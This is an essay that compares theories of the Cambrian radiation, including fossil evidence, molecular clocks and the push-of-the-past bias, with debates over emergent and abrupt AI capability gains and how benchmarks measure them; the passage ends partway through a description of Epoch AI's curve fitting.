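# What theories of evolutionary radiations suggest about abrupt AI capability gains

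## The Cambrian radiation and the question about AI

In an evolutionary radiation, one lineage produces many kinds of descendants in a short time relative to its history. Darwin's finches are a small example. A single ancestral population reached the Galápagos Islands and gave rise to more than a dozen species with different beaks and diets. The most famous example is the Cambrian radiation, often called the Cambrian explosion. It began in the sea about 540 million years ago, and within about 20 to 25 million years most of the major animal groups had left fossils, including early relatives of insects, snails and vertebrates.

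Biologists have argued since Darwin's time about why such bursts happen when they do. Their answers may be relevant to artificial intelligence because some gains in AI capability (what a system can do when well prompted and equipped) seem to have been abrupt, meaning much faster than the earlier trend in the same measure. The biology might help people anticipate further jumps, but only if the causes of radiations have counterparts in AI development.

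### From the Ediacaran to the Burgess Shale

The Ediacaran is the period before the Cambrian. Its best-known fossils are soft-bodied organisms, many shaped like fronds, that lived fixed to the seafloor or moved very little. It is hard to tell which of them were animals. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (2024) relies most on the rangeomorphs as evidence of early animals. These are frond-like forms that some researchers now place near the base of the animal tree. The paper treats claims of older animals, such as sponges from 890 million years ago, as doubtful.

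Geologists mark the start of the Cambrian by the first appearance of a kind of burrow, *Treptichnus pedum*, in a rock section in Newfoundland. The International Commission on Stratigraphy (2026), which keeps the official geological time scale, dates that boundary to 538.8 million years ago, give or take 0.6 million, and the end of the period to 486.85 million, give or take 1.5 million. Geologists can call a change "sudden" on a time scale where the margin of error at the start of the period is about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

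| Million years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 635 | The Ediacaran period begins |
| 574 | Rangeomorphs, perhaps the oldest good evidence of animals |
| 565 | Fossil burrows, possibly the first sign of animal movement |
| 538.8 | The Cambrian period begins |
| about 521 | Oldest known trilobites |
| about 518 | Chengjiang fossils, Yunnan, China |
| about 505 | Burgess Shale fossils, British Columbia, Canada |
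| 486.85 | The Cambrian period ends |

Chengjiang and the Burgess Shale matter out of proportion to their size because their rocks preserve soft tissue, while most fossil sites yield only shells and other hard parts. Paleontologists can study guts, eyes and limbs there, and have found animals as odd as *Opabinia*, which had five eyes. They still dispute how much of the radiation's apparent suddenness comes from evolution and how much from the luck of preservation.

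A phylum is a major branch of the animal tree whose members share a basic body plan. Arthropods, for example, are the phylum with jointed legs and external skeletons, which includes insects, crabs and the extinct trilobites. Bilaterians are the branch of animals whose bodies have a front, a back, and left and right sides that roughly mirror each other, such as earthworms but not jellyfish. Most phyla are bilaterian, and much of the Cambrian puzzle concerns them.

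Diversity is the number of species or other kinds in a group, and disparity is how much those kinds differ in form. Beetles are extremely diverse, with several hundred thousand named species, but nearly all have a recognizable beetle form. The radiodonts, a group of early arthropods, are a Cambrian example of high disparity. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Led Life to Flourish Roughly 520 Million Years Ago?*, the paleontologist Gaëtan Potin puts the smallest at under an inch long and the largest at more than six feet. Some grasped prey, some sifted sediment, and others combed plankton out of the water.

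Diversity and disparity can move in opposite directions. One common way to measure disparity is to score each kind of animal on a list of traits and average the differences over all pairs. Suppose a fauna has three equally different kinds, and ten near-copies of one of them then evolve. Diversity rises from 3 to 13, but 55 of the 78 possible pairs are now nearly identical, so average disparity falls to less than a third of its earlier value. The Cambrian stands out because disparity rose so much so early.

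### The proposed causes

Some explanations for the Cambrian radiation appeal to an environmental threshold, such as oxygen rising to the level that large, active animals need. Others appeal to a key innovation, a new trait that let a lineage use resources or habitats it could not use before, such as a more flexible genetic system for laying out the body. A third group appeals to ecological opportunity, which is food and living space that a lineage could reach and few competitors used. Others appeal to ecological feedback, as when predators favour armoured prey and armoured prey in turn favour stronger predators. Many biologists think that several of these causes had to act together.

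That last position has a good deal of support. Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* that the candidate drivers do not exclude one another. They also complain that the link between a proposed cause and the radiation is "often little more than anecdotal", and that there have been few attempts to quantify it. Chipman, a biologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, goes further in a preprint, arguing that the radiation was not a single event but a cascade of linked events, each with numerous causes of its own.

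A cause that explains how animal groups spread may not explain how they originated. *Low oxygen but dynamic marine redox conditions permitted the Cambrian Radiation* (2025), a study of rocks in Siberia, accepts that more oxygen could have helped existing animal groups to expand. But it finds that more oxygen provides no definitive mechanism for the origin of new groups, or of traits such as skeletons and segmented bodies. Anyone who applies an explanation like this elsewhere has to know whether it was meant to explain spread or origin.

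### How AI developers measure progress

Most of the AI systems at issue are language models. These are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate for a standard model is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can increase compute by building a larger model, training on more text, or both.

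Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but nobody expects one, since text is partly unpredictable.

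A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to the resources spent. A simple version is L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants estimated from the data. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 percent of the loss above E. The curve is smooth, so sudden gains in AI would have to appear in some other quantity or come from a change of method.

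That other quantity is usually the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software bugs to fix. Benchmark scores are closer than loss to what people mean by ability, but they depend on which tasks the designers chose and how they give credit, and they may not rise as smoothly as the loss falls.

The main change in training in recent years is the heavy use of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check or another model rates the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers have used this to produce reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss does not capture these gains because it measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, not whether it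 succeeds at a task.

### Who has compared the two

The comparison predates current AI systems. In 2017, *Notes from an apocalypse*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, presented the Cambrian as a case for people interested in intelligence explosions, the hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence. In its account, oxygen first allowed a more powerful metabolism. Hox genes, which control the layout of the body from front to back, then made it easier to evolve new body plans. Eyes and other long-distance senses made hunting worthwhile, so prey had to avoid being eaten as well as feed themselves. Where a single need would favor only a few designs, competing needs allow many compromises that work about equally well, so many more kinds of animal can coexist.

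The author draws two general lessons from this. Before the burst, there was a large store of energy that nothing yet exploited. New layers of abstraction, modeled here on the Hox genes, also arose and let evolution search among large rearrangements instead of small ones. On this account, neither produces new forms directly. Early successes disturb the existing order, which makes room for others. The author declines to extend the metaphor further.

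These lessons about AI are suggestive but very loose, and someone writing in 1840 could have applied both to the railways. The unexploited energy might correspond to cheap computer chips, the text of the internet or investors' money, and the essay does not specify which. The layers of abstraction could be programming languages or the features inside a neural network.

Douglas Erwin, a paleobiologist who has written books on the Cambrian and on the origin of novelty, is more guarded. In *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, a 2026 interview in Nautilus, he gives little weight to AI that replaces programmers or changes how people search the web. Other aspects strike him as genuinely new because they seem to open spaces of possibility that nobody could have anticipated and to do things that no one could do before, but he adds, "I don't understand enough about it to know whether that's really true."

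Erwin's view of theory is perhaps more useful here than his view of AI. He thinks that biology, technology and culture can share a conceptual framework that separates the appearance of something new from its later success. He does not believe in a universal equation for novelty, and tells Nautilus that his physicist friends who do are deluded. If he is right, nobody can forecast AI progress directly from the fossil record, and any argument from one to the other has to be made mechanism by mechanism.

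### A test for the comparison

*A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (Ruiz-Trillo, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme by the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. She divided any analogy into known similarities (the positive analogy), known differences (the negative analogy), and properties that nobody yet knows whether the two things share (the neutral analogy). New hypotheses come from the neutral part.

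In their own example, the smartphone combined cameras, music players and internet access that separate industries had already developed, and an operating system made the combination possible. Similarly, most of the genes that biologists once thought were special to animals also exist in single-celled relatives, and one estimate leaves only about 25 that are unique to animals. An obvious difference is that engineers planned the phone. Biologists don't yet know whether the first animals also arose more from a new system of control over existing parts than from any new gene. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues expect the count of 25 to shrink as biologists sequence more of those relatives, but it might not.

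For radiations and AI, the same idea gives a test with three conditions. First, each quantity in the biological explanation must have a measurable counterpart in AI. Second, if more of the biological cause produces the burst through a certain mechanism, more of its counterpart must affect AI through the same kind of mechanism. Third, the comparison must yield a prediction that could prove false.

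A weak example is the phrase "a Cambrian explosion of apps", which suits the recent surge in software written with AI tools. New releases on Apple's App Store doubled in the first half of 2026, while downloads grew by 2 percent (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that new app releases accelerated sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge.

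The number of apps is a poor measure of a radiation because it corresponds to diversity and does not measure disparity. Ten thousand near-identical to-do lists would count as a large radiation. Apps also differ from species in that an app can stay in a store with no users, while a species lasts only as long as its members find food and reproduce. Apps with a lasting audience would be a better counterpart to species, and Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience.

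The causes look different too. When a lineage radiates into open niches, unused resources support the new species. For apps, code became easier to write, which resembles a rise in the birth rate more than a new supply of food. Using data on more than 100,000 developers, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the full set of AI coding tools multiplied lines of code about seventeenfold but finished releases by only 1.3. They attribute the gap to the human work, such as review, still needed to turn code into a product.

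People who use the phrase are usually describing the many new apps they have seen rather than making a prediction. But the open-niche version implies that total use should rise as new apps reach people whom the old ones did not serve. Demirer and colleagues found no such rise in any of the four marketplaces during the first three months after launch. A defender could answer that three months is too short, since new organisms have often stayed rare for a long time before they flourished. The defender could add that the data cannot separate poor apps from good ones that users have yet to discover. This reply is fair if the defender also names a date by which use should have risen.

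## How abrupt the Cambrian radiation was

Paleontologists who disagree about how sudden the Cambrian radiation was are often dating different events. A lineage originates when two populations stop interbreeding, though their members may still look alike. Differences in form build up afterwards, at a rate that can vary. Fossils appear later still, once some descendants are large, common or hard enough to leave traces in rock that survives. Ecosystems change when the new animals begin to eat one another and churn up the seafloor. Any of these developments could have been abrupt while the others were slow, much as an AI system's benchmark score can jump while its pretraining loss falls smoothly.

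### The first fossils

Until recently, the start of the Cambrian looked like a sharp boundary in the fossil record of bilaterians. As late as 2020, *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* (Budd and Mann, 2020) stated that nobody had found an indisputable body fossil of a crown-group bilaterian from before the Cambrian. A crown group consists of the last common ancestor of a group's living members and all of that ancestor's descendants. Extinct relatives that branched off earlier belong to the stem group. Older burrows and trails suggested that some kind of bilaterian had existed before the Cambrian, but they gave little idea of its anatomy.

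The Jiangchuan fossils, from Yunnan in southwest China, blur that line. A team from Yunnan University and Oxford described them in *Science* in April 2026. Oxford University's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* reports more than 700 specimens, between 554 and 539 million years old. They include worm-like bilaterians, possible early comb jellies and the oldest known deuterostomes, the branch of bilaterians that contains both starfish and vertebrates. These deuterostomes had a U-shaped body on a stalk and caught food with a pair of tentacles. The team places them on the same branch as starfish and acorn worms. If that is right, the lineage leading to vertebrates had already split off.

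Budd and Mann's sentence is then out of date, though it is hard to tell by how much, because the fossils could predate the Cambrian by anywhere from almost nothing to 15 million years.

How these animals fossilized may matter as much as their age. Most Ediacaran sites preserve organisms as impressions in sandstone. At Jiangchuan they survive as thin carbon films, as in the Burgess Shale. The films show guts, feeding structures and organs of movement. Ross Anderson, one of the team, thinks complex animals may seem absent from other Ediacaran sites because such films are rare in rocks of that age. If he is right, some of the Cambrian's suddenness comes from better preservation. Search effort matters too, since these rocks had yielded only algae before the Yunnan group spent nearly ten years looking for animals.

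However, rocks that preserve fossils as carbon films do not always contain animals. The Miaohe Biota, also from South China and about 551 million years old, preserves algae in much the same way but has no certain animals. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, infer that something else kept animals out of the Miaohe rocks, perhaps local ecology or some detail of the chemistry. Anderson is also an author of that paper.

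New fossils have begun to fill a similar gap on the Cambrian side of the boundary. Most unambiguous body fossils of segmented animals date from about 521 million years ago or later, although such animals may have left earlier trace fossils. *Dawn of segmented bilaterians unveiled by soft-bodied fossils in microbial pseudomorphs* (Han et al., 2026) reports millimetre-scale segmented animals from the lowest Cambrian of South China, in which microbes replaced the soft body and preserved its shape. The journal's reviewers found the preservation convincing but were less satisfied with the argument that the animals had true segments rather than just surface rings.

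None of this makes the order of the fossils meaningless. Budd and Mann list five stages, each of which logically requires the one before it:

| Million years ago | First fossil evidence of |
|---|---|
| 571 | Animals of any kind |
| 566 | Animals with muscles, from their trails |
| 556 | Bilaterians, including stem groups |
| 546 | Crown-group bilaterians, from burrows |
| 535 | A living branch within the bilaterians |

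They then ask how long each group could have existed before leaving a fossil. Their simulation assigns each group a random delay between its origin and its first fossil. If the average delay is much more than 10 million years, the groups rarely appear in the right order, because some groups that originated later leave fossils before older ones do. They conclude that the fossil dates are probably within about 10 million years of the true dates of origin.

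That is a clever use of poor data, but it assumes the waits are independent. If all the early groups were tiny, or if the right kind of rock was scarce everywhere, every date would be late by a similar amount and the order would stay the same. Jiangchuan also moves the last date in the table back by between 4 and 19 million years.

### The origin of lineages

Biologists can use molecular clocks to date lineages that left no fossils. DNA changes over time, so the longer two lineages have been apart, the more their sequences differ. Suppose each lineage changes 1 percent of its sites every 10 million years, and two species now differ at 10 percent of sites. Because both lineages have been changing, the difference between them grows by about 2 percentage points every 10 million years, so they separated about 50 million years ago.

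Wray and colleagues started a long dispute in 1996 when they used the method to date the origin of animals. According to *beyond rocks vs clocks*, an essay on the blog Extinct, their result implied that animals had existed for nearly half their history without leaving an unambiguous trace in the rocks. Early clocks like theirs assumed a predictable rate of change. Newer "relaxed" clocks allow the rate to differ between lineages, and they need fossils to tie the evolutionary tree to actual dates. A minimum age for a group is easy to justify, because the group must be at least as old as its oldest certain fossil. To set a maximum, researchers look for a deposit that should contain the group if it existed at the time, but does not.

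The answer depends heavily on the choice of that deposit. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* took its maximum ages from two Chinese deposits, Lantian and Weng'an, that contain finely preserved algae or microscopic organisms but no certain animals. It put the origin of animals between 613 and 593 million years ago, averaged over all its models. Lole Durbin and colleagues reused that clock and changed the maximum, but kept the assumptions that sponges branched off first and that closely related lineages evolve at similar rates. The first row below gives the original paper's estimate under its main settings, and the other rows give Durbin and colleagues' estimates.

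| Oldest date allowed for animals (million years ago) | Estimated origin of animals | Estimated origin of bilaterians |
|---|---|---|
| 609 (Lantian, China) | 594 ± 4 | 573 ± 5 |
| 751 (Grand Canyon region, USA) | 746 ± 27 | 667 ± 26 |
| 791 (Svalbard) | 772 ± 40 | 682 ± 33 |
| about 830 (Bitter Springs, Australia) | 791 ± 54 | 692 ± 41 |
| about 1,000 (Lakhanda, Siberia) or 2,300 (first large rise in oxygen) | 814 ± 90 | 705 ± 55 |

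They argue against the younger limits by comparing Weng'an with the Kheseen Biota of Mongolia, which shares ten kinds of microfossil with it, formed in a similar setting, and preserves ridges less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The Kheseen Biota contains no certain animal fossils, even though it is less than 550 million years old and animals were plentiful elsewhere by then. If a deposit of this type can lack fossils of animals that certainly existed, the lack of animals at Weng'an is weak evidence that none had evolved. The comparison between Miaohe and Jiangchuan raises the same doubt about Lantian.

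This seems to me a persuasive argument against the young limits.

It is a weaker argument for the range that Lole Durbin and colleagues prefer, 800 to 700 million years ago. In every row but the last, the estimated origin of animals falls within 50 million years of the limit they chose, and the error bars shrink as the limit gets younger, even though the DNA is the same. They concede that the older deposits also fall short of their own criteria for a reliable limit, and suggest giving such a limit 70 percent confidence instead of the usual 97.5 percent.

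They have some independent support. Rocks about 650 million years old contain chemical remains that resemble the sterols of living sponges. Algae and chemical change after burial can produce traces of the same compounds, but Lole Durbin and colleagues see a growing consensus that the amounts and combinations point to sponges. *Ediacaran origin* regards this evidence as doubtful. It also gives more weight to the failure of long searches to find animals at Lantian and Weng'an, and that disagreement explains most of the gap between the two dates.

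Budd and Mann raise a different objection, to molecular clocks in general. They simulated 40 evolutionary trees, each with 200 living species and a true age of 100 million years. They varied the growth rates so that the expected number of species ranged from 20 to 2,000. They then simulated DNA evolving along the branches and estimated the trees' ages with BEAST2, a standard dating program. It overestimated the ages of groups that were larger than expected and underestimated the ages of those that were smaller. Unusually large groups tend to get that way by branching a great deal early on, and a program that models branching as steady adds extra time to account for it.

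Budd and Mann's result implies that a molecular clock would give an estimate of about 625 million years for a group twice its expected size that began 545 million years ago. If the bilaterian dates in the last four rows of the table were too old in the same proportion, the true dates would be roughly 580 to 615 million years ago, still well before the Cambrian. The error would be larger for a more oversized group. The size of the correction is uncertain because Lole Durbin and colleagues used a different program, which handles the calibrated branches differently. *Ediacaran origin* adds that arthropods, the obvious example of an oversized group, show no great mismatch: fossils suggest an origin at or after about 550 million years ago, and clocks suggest 589 to 545 million.

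The dispute is narrower than the headline dates suggest. In every run by Lole Durbin and colleagues, most of the branching after the first few splits comes later than 635 million years ago. Cunningham, Liu and colleagues, in *The origin of animals*, likewise note that modern clocks do not predict crown-group members of most phyla before the Cambrian. The Jiangchuan fossils also provide modest support for the clocks. *Ediacaran origin* had dated the first deuterostomes to between 574 and 558 million years ago, about 40 million years before the oldest fossils it accepted, and the Jiangchuan fossils close at least half of that gap.

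If animals originated early, their missing fossils still need an explanation. Lole Durbin and colleagues suggest that low oxygen and scarce food favoured small, thin animals, and point out that nematode worms have a very poor marine fossil record even though they are abundant today. Budd and Mann reply that many separate lineages would then have had to become large at about the same time, after staying small for tens of millions of years. Other large organisms left fossils in the Ediacaran, so large bodies were possible then.

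### The rate of change in form

Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013) estimated how quickly arthropods evolved, using about 50 kinds to represent the whole phylum. According to Budd and Mann, the study found that if arthropods originated about 555 million years ago, as their fossils suggest, both anatomy and DNA changed very rapidly in the early lineages and then slowed. An earlier origin gives a lower initial rate, partly because the same changes are spread over more time. A hundred changes in 20 million years average five per million years, but fewer than two if the lineage began 40 million years earlier. Uncertainty about the dates therefore makes every measured burst in form uncertain too.

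Budd and Mann also noticed that the amount of change per new lineage in the arthropod data stayed about constant through time, so the early arthropods changed quickly when their lineages were branching quickly. There are three possible explanations, and the data are not enough to choose between them. The true origin might be older, which would make both estimated rates too high. The method might also misplace changes on the tree of an unusually large group. Or some ecological process may tie branching to change in form, in which case the burst was real.

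Trilobites are a useful check because their hard skeletons left a much denser fossil record. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* (2022) discusses an earlier study that used changes in anatomy as a clock. That study found fairly even rates across the Cambrian, at most slightly higher near its beginning, and inferred that trilobites originated in the first stage of the period, well before their oldest fossils. But its rates came from trilobites no older than 519 million years. Forcing the origin forward to 522 million years ago required faster evolution at the base of the tree but hardly changed the later rates. So trilobites may have evolved very fast for a few million years before anyone can observe them, or at an ordinary pace for longer. In either case, any burst was largely over by the time their fossil record became good.

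### The push of the past

Successful groups also tend to start fast for a statistical reason. Groups that happen to branch quickly at the start are less likely to die out, so a sample of long-lived groups contains a higher share of fast starters than all groups together would. *History is written by the victors* (Budd and Mann, 2018) explains this effect, which earlier work by Nee and colleagues named the "push of the past".

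If 800 groups start with one species each, and in every round each species has an even chance of splitting in two or dying out, the total number of species stays the same on average. After one round, about 400 groups are gone and 400 have two species. After the next, about 100 of those have died out, 200 still have two species and 100 have four. The 300 survivors now average 2.67 species. Someone who knew only these 300 would see every group double in the first round and the average group grow by a third in the second, and might look for a cause of the slowdown, even though the chances of splitting and dying out were the same in both rounds.

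Budd and Mann derive the size of the effect for a more realistic model. Let λ be the rate at which species split, μ the rate at which they die out, and s the chance that a group starting from one species survives to the present. A group that has already split in two survives unless both branches fail, so its chance is

1 − (1 − s)² = s(2 − s)

A group that has just split is 2 − s times as likely to survive as one that has not. Early splits are therefore overrepresented among survivors by that factor, and the apparent rate of splitting at the start is (2 − s)λ. For ancient groups s is small, so the rate is close to 2λ. No extinctions need to be subtracted at the beginning, because losing the only species would have ended the group. Over time the net rate of growth falls from about 2λ to its underlying value, λ − μ.

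In one of their examples, a group with a speciation rate (λ) of 0.5107 and an extinction rate (μ) of 0.5 per species per million years reaches 10,000 living species after 500 million years. The underlying growth rate is about 0.01, but the expected rate at the start for a surviving group is about 1, roughly a hundred times higher. Only 2.1 percent of groups with these parameters last 500 million years, and half go extinct within 2 million. Individual survivors vary a great deal, and some start slowly.

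A related bias affects trees built from living species alone. *Trees of Unusual Size* (Pennell, Sarver and Harmon, 2012) simulated groups with constant rates of speciation and extinction and found that those that grew larger than expected tended to show an early burst anyway. Researchers often choose large groups to study, and arthropods are among the largest.

The survivors in these models did diversify quickly, so the push of the past is compatible with a real Cambrian radiation. However, it weakens the case for inferring a special cause, such as a key innovation, from a fast start. It is also limited as an explanation of the Cambrian because the model counts species. It applies to body form only if form changes more when species split more often, and the evidence for that is mixed. Budd and Mann think that the fossils record a true radiation of bilaterians.

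### Ecosystems and the case for one long radiation

The evidence on ecosystems is more indirect. Trails from about 566 million years ago imply animals with muscles, and more complex trails follow about 10 million years later. Larger burrows and animals with mineral skeletons appear in roughly the last 10 million years of the Ediacaran. Shells and arthropod tracks appear early in the Cambrian, and the Chengjiang fossils show a varied community by 518 million years ago. Ecosystems therefore seem to have built up over nearly 50 million years. But tracks and burrows are poor evidence of who ate whom, so food webs could have changed faster than they show. Complex food webs may also have needed more oxygen than the first animals did.

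Servais and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that the Cambrian explosion and the Great Ordovician Biodiversification Event, a large rise in marine diversity in the period after the Cambrian, were parts of one long radiation through the early Palaeozoic. The clock in *Ediacaran origin* somewhat supports a long timescale, since it spreads the origins of the phyla over a little under 100 million years. But that range is measured from the oldest plausible date for any phylum to the youngest plausible date for any other, so uncertainty in the dates lengthens it.

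A long radiation could still contain a burst of new body plans. Diversity can rise steadily for 100 million years while most of the disparity between body plans arises near the beginning, and a count of species or genera would not show this early burst. Budd and Mann's sequence of fossils is evidence that bilaterians really did diversify around the start of the Cambrian, regardless of how the number of species changed afterwards.

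Animals may have originated about 55 million or 250 million years before the Cambrian, depending on the molecular clock used, so their origin no longer looks closely tied to the period. The spread of recognizable bilaterian body plans still looks abrupt. The Jiangchuan deuterostomes are between 21 and 36 million years older than the Chengjiang animals, depending on the true age of Jiangchuan, and *Ediacaran origin* places the beginnings of many phyla in or near that interval. The interval is about 4 to 7 percent of the time since it began, but it spans more than 20 million generations for an animal that breeds once a year.

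## How abrupt gains in AI capability are

People who call a gain in AI capability abrupt may mean that a model acquired an ability in a short part of its training, or that a large model has an ability that smaller models in the same family lack. They may also mean that the best scores started rising at a faster yearly rate, or that a score was higher than forecast. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others; for example, a score may be higher than forecast only because the forecast was bad.

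### Small models and large ones

The dispute over emergent abilities was at first about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, and inferred that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, scores stay near random guessing up to some critical scale and then climb well above it.

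One example from Wei and colleagues is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much compute. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

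The Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, better illustrates how hard these jumps were to foresee. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the problem was its design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

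Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the models were scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable change. Exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for an almost correct answer, is a typical discontinuous metric.

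Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0001% | 1 step |
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |

On a task that requires 20 correct steps, raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 12 to 36 to 82 percent. The earlier improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 is much larger, but on a test with 100 such tasks, it would probably raise the number of correct answers only from zero to about one. Anyone who looked only at the test results would conclude that there was no progress at first and then a sudden jump.

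This explains jumps on tasks where many parts must all be right, such as long sums. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. However, they could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

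Compounding cannot explain a jump on a multiple-choice question, where the model only has to pick one option. Accuracy could still mislead, since a model gets no credit until the right option overtakes the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, C-Eval and MMLU, the latter covering 57 subjects. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three improved markedly only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

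Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain every jump either. In their analysis, 8 percent of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest jumps stayed emergent, according to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers had picked out these datasets for their jumps, so they are poor evidence of how common emergence is. The push of the past creates a similar problem in biology, where the groups people study are often those that diversified quickly at first.

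A jump can matter even when the scoring creates it. One false step invalidates a proof, and a company might give an AI a 20-step job if it completes the whole job 82 percent of the time, but not if it does so 36 percent of the time. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, a run ends when the player's character dies, so winning requires surviving every fight. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. A modest gain in the quality of each decision might account for much of that improvement.

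The formula is crude, because a model that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than p²⁰, and average success will rise more gradually if some problems are harder than others. Still, a developer who tracked accuracy per step could anticipate the rise in success, provided someone had broken the task into steps beforehand.

### Luck in training

Zhao and colleagues found another way that a gradual change can look like a jump. A number called the seed sets a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Researchers usually train only one model at each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers, with sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits.

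At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models handling the longer sums well and the rest mostly failing. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. If the chance of success were 30, 45, 60 and 75 percent at four sizes, the most common result would change between the second size and the third, although the chance rose by 15 points each time. A researcher who trained only one model per size would see a jump at a size determined by chance.

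Some thresholds are still real. Models with a single layer never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were. When Zhao and colleagues held the width fixed and added layers, a cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, though most runs still failed. Models may therefore be able to learn a skill at a much smaller size than the one at which a developer first sees it.

The clusters are also evidence against part of Schaeffer's argument, because the models still formed two groups under a continuous measure. Zhao and colleagues recorded the worst loss on any token in the answer instead of marking each sum right or wrong.

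They then tried a setup closer to a real language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset its final layers to random values, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, nearly every version scored about zero. At 10 percent, the versions split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the score for random guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. A model three times larger did so at 10 percent.

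The models that scored near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form, so this experiment is mainly about learning a format and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Resetting the last layers is also a low-compute substitute for training from scratch. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times, so it is unknown how much of what a new model can do is due to luck.

### During a single training run

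Du and colleagues measured checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, so their threshold also describes how one model changes over time. They propose defining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition applies whether a model reached the lower loss by being larger or by training for longer.

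A model can gain a skill suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The average loss falls by only 0.00025, too little to notice on a graph. Many skills learned suddenly at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows Schaeffer's advice to use continuous measures and look inside the model, and still finds discontinuous behaviour. This shows that the advice does not remove every jump. But small models learn far fewer things at once than large ones do, and only the developer sees a jump halfway through training, because everyone else sees only finished models.

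### Progress since 2023

The public record of finished models is good enough to test whether progress has sped up. The most careful attempt is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which the research group published in April. It uses four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.
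- The time horizon, from the AI evaluation group METR, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI used its logarithm, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.
- An index of mathematical ability combines several mathematics benchmarks.
- A similar index covers WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

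Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which could differ in height and slope. A third was a line with at most one bend, placed wherever it fitted the data best. The other five could steepen continuously. The most extreme of these was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

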